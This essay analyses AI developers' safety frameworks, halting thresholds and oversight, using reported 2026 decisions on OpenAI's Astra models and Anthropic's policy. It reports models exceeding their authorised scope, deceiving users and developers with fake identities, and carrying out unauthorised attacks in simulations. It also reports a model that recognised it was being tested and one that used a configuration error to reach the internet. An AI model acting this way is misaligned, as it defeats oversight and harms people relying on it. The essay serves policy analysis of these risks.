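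Anthropic commits to delay development or deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that passes the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it loses its lead first. Anthropic also has commitments for cases where it is confident that other developers are following its recommendations for the industry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* summarized the February version as saying that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model once a competitor had released a comparable one. Anthropic has since clarified that it can still pause in any case, and the July version adds that it would strongly consider doing so.

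Under the two clauses, if a company is unsure what its rivals are doing, OpenAI's usual requirements remain in force, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay.

Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the world may become less safe. In the running example, this would mean that halting a dangerous model no longer has a loss of zero. If the loss is *h*, halting is better than restricting when:

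10(1 − *p*) + *hp* < 2(1 − *p*) + 20*p*, or *p* > 8/(28 − *h*)

With no such side effect, the threshold is 28.6%, as before. It rises to 34.8% if *h* is 5 and to 61.5% if *h* is 15. If *h* is 20 or more, the pause causes at least as much harm as a restricted release of the dangerous model, so halting is never best. Anthropic's argument therefore supports a higher threshold for halting, but it supports giving up halts altogether only if pausing does that much harm.

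A company can easily persuade itself that its rivals are worse, so Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about competitors' models and protections.

### Three decisions in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September with expanded safeguards. A reader of Anthropic's policy could have predicted the safeguards, because Anthropic had promised to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological misuse. The policy also requires a published risk analysis for any new public model that is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed. But a reader could not have predicted the release itself, because no test score in the policy would have prevented it and the policy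 equally allowed Anthropic to hold the model back.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is a harder test because the framework does specify a halt for Critical models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity abilities. Help Net Security reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold and paused many other tasks until it could move them to more secure systems, while some smaller-scale training continued. In September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and released it with limits on its strongest cyber functions.

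A reader of the framework could have predicted the hold in August, but not what would end it, because the framework doesn't define the Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before that happened, so the rewrite does not show that it was changing the rules to suit Astra. But people who already knew what Astra could do were deciding which standard should apply to models like it.

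In late September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. Jain gave no scores or threshold. The framework would not have helped anyone predict the decision, because its three main areas don't include exceeding instructions, which it mentions only when listing possible safeguards against a misaligned model.

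Jain mentioned losses on both sides. A model that keeps strictly within its instructions may give up too easily when a task gets hard, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to this than earlier models. OpenAI evidently thought the improvement did not justify the extra overreach.

The two Astra decisions show roughly where OpenAI's unpublished bar lies. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its task. If so, OpenAI took the stricter action on the model with the worse results, and the bar was somewhere between the two models. GPT-6 Astra also had problems. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models, including creating fake identities to deceive software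 developers. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, so the rate in real use could be different. Without comparable scores for both models, outsiders cannot tell how far apart their results were.

### Reviews at every stage

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a broader process in which a model moves from research in isolated systems to use by employees and then to release to customers. The model needs a safety review before each move. OpenAI also now trains frontier models without live internet access and prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

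Suppose a model must pass three independent reviews, each of which passes 10% of dangerous models and 80% of acceptable ones. Only 0.1% of dangerous models would reach customers, but 49% of acceptable ones would be blocked. In practice the reviews will share some weaknesses, so more dangerous models would get through. Later reviews should still add information, because employees using the model may find problems that did not appear when it was tested in isolation.

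The account is less clear about who decides. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The account also gives no limit on how often a model can return to the same review. That matters for GPT-6.1 Astra because, as Jackson reports, OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same base model.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same account, reports that on 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Stopping a model quickly limits the harm from continuing to test while the evidence is unclear, at least if someone notices the problem.

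Anthropic's most important later decision concerned the AI research threshold. One way to meet that threshold is for AI progress to reach twice the pace expected without significant help from AI, if automation is a plausible cause. If models would otherwise improve by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it.

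Both statements can be true, but the July policy doesn't make clear what should happen when they are. The policy requires an outside review of a redacted report for a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says its newest released model has not. The duty to delay also covers models that Anthropic will soon develop, so it could already apply if Anthropic had a clear lead. If a company can meet a threshold before any of its models does, the rule should specify a separate action for that case.

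Anthropic postponed early training of its next model to January, although no threshold in its policy required the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and alignment work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that developers can change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice. In terms of the running example, the delay is meant to lower the prior risk before anyone tests the model, so a rule that begins with test results cannot recommend it.

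### Linking safeguard tests to a risk threshold

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, by AISI and its collaborators, contains a more explicit rule. The paper presents an example safety case for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help criminals. The argument goes from test results to an action in four steps.

1. Red-teamers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort a criminal would need. It can test each safeguard separately and then combine the results.
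2. An "uplift model" uses that effort, together with tests of the assistant's abilities and estimates of who might misuse it, to calculate how much harm the assistant would add.
3. The developer deploys the assistant if the added harm is below a threshold set in advance.
4. After release, continued testing or rewards for reporting jailbreaks keep the estimate up to date. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer improves the safeguards or changes the release.

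As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people a year would try to use the assistant for a certain crime, and its help would raise their chance of success from 2% to 10%. Without safeguards, the assistant would add 1,000 × 0.08 = 80 crimes a year. If red-teamers need 40 hours to get past the safeguards, and 5% of those people would persist that long, it would add 4 crimes a year. The developer can deploy if the threshold is 5. If someone then publishes a trick that takes two hours, and half of those people would persist that long, the figure rises to 40 and the developer has to act.

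This answers how good the safeguards must be, a question OpenAI's framework leaves open. The weakest part is the estimate of how long criminals would persist. If the share who persist long enough were 7% instead of 5%, the assistant would add 5.6 crimes and fail the test. Red-teaming alone cannot measure that share.

A threshold on added harm also ignores benefits. It would forbid an assistant that added 6 crimes a year and saved thousands of lives, and allow a useless one that added 4. A regulator may accept that to get a simpler rule, but the threshold then stands in for the losses, and somebody has to justify it. AISI notes that other developers may need stricter thresholds or a different kind of argument, such as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

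### Numbers or judgement

The case for numerical thresholds is that other people can check them. AISI argues that developers who can set thresholds on measured safeguard performance can make transparent decisions about deployment. A threshold fixed in advance is also harder to change after a bad result.

Critics reply that the estimates are too poor to support such precision. The cybersecurity experts in Murray and colleagues' study disagreed widely about basic quantities such as the number of attackers. A published threshold also gives developers a reason to produce estimates that meet it. Capability thresholds avoid some of these estimates because testers can measure what a model does. But the same ability can cause very different amounts of harm depending on who has access to it, so using a capability threshold still requires a judgement about safeguards.

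Numerical thresholds also require judgement. Anthropic's AI research threshold is partly numerical, and METR, a non-profit evaluator, had unusual access to the relevant data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That does not by itself meet the threshold, which compares the current pace with what the pace would be without significant help from AI. Someone has to estimate that hypothetical pace and decide how much of the increase is due to automation.

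However, words alone can hide disagreements that affect the decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that existing protections are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 70%, and another 10% and 55%. The first reader would then put the chance that the model is dangerous and the protections fail at 0.3%, and the second at 4.5%. The developer in the running example should deploy at a posterior risk of 0.3% but restrict at 4.5%.

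The best compromise, which Koessler and colleagues recommend, is to use numerical estimates to inform the decision but not to settle it. A developer could publish a default threshold and explain any departure from it in writing. Outsiders could then see whether the exceptions always favour release.

### Whether a company should decide alone

Jackson thinks that OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but that no private company should make such decisions. Companies profit from having the best model on the market, and even if OpenAI acts responsibly, its competitors may take advantage of the delay. The running example supports this concern because a developer that bore only a tenth of the harm would not halt until the posterior risk reached 80%.

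CBS News cites David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who thinks that companies should manage the risks themselves. Companies know their models best, and OpenAI's own tests revealed the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra. Regulators can also have bad incentives. If a regulator took the blame for harmful releases but bore only a tenth of the loss from needless caution, it would restrict any model with a posterior risk above 0.25% and halt any above 3.8%. The thresholds that suit society in the example are 2.4% and 28.6%.

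Both problems are reasons for whoever makes the decision to publish the losses and let someone else check them. Amodei goes further and wants regulators to be able to block training, internal use and commercial release if the risks are unacceptable. In the meantime, both companies have promised to let outside evaluators work inside them.

OpenAI announced its programme in November, with staff from four organisations. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four,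 said it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Under these limits, the assessors can check whether the results OpenAI gives them support its decision. They would probably need to hear from the staff who ran the tests to find out if OpenAI had left out a failed run or moved a threshold after a bad result.
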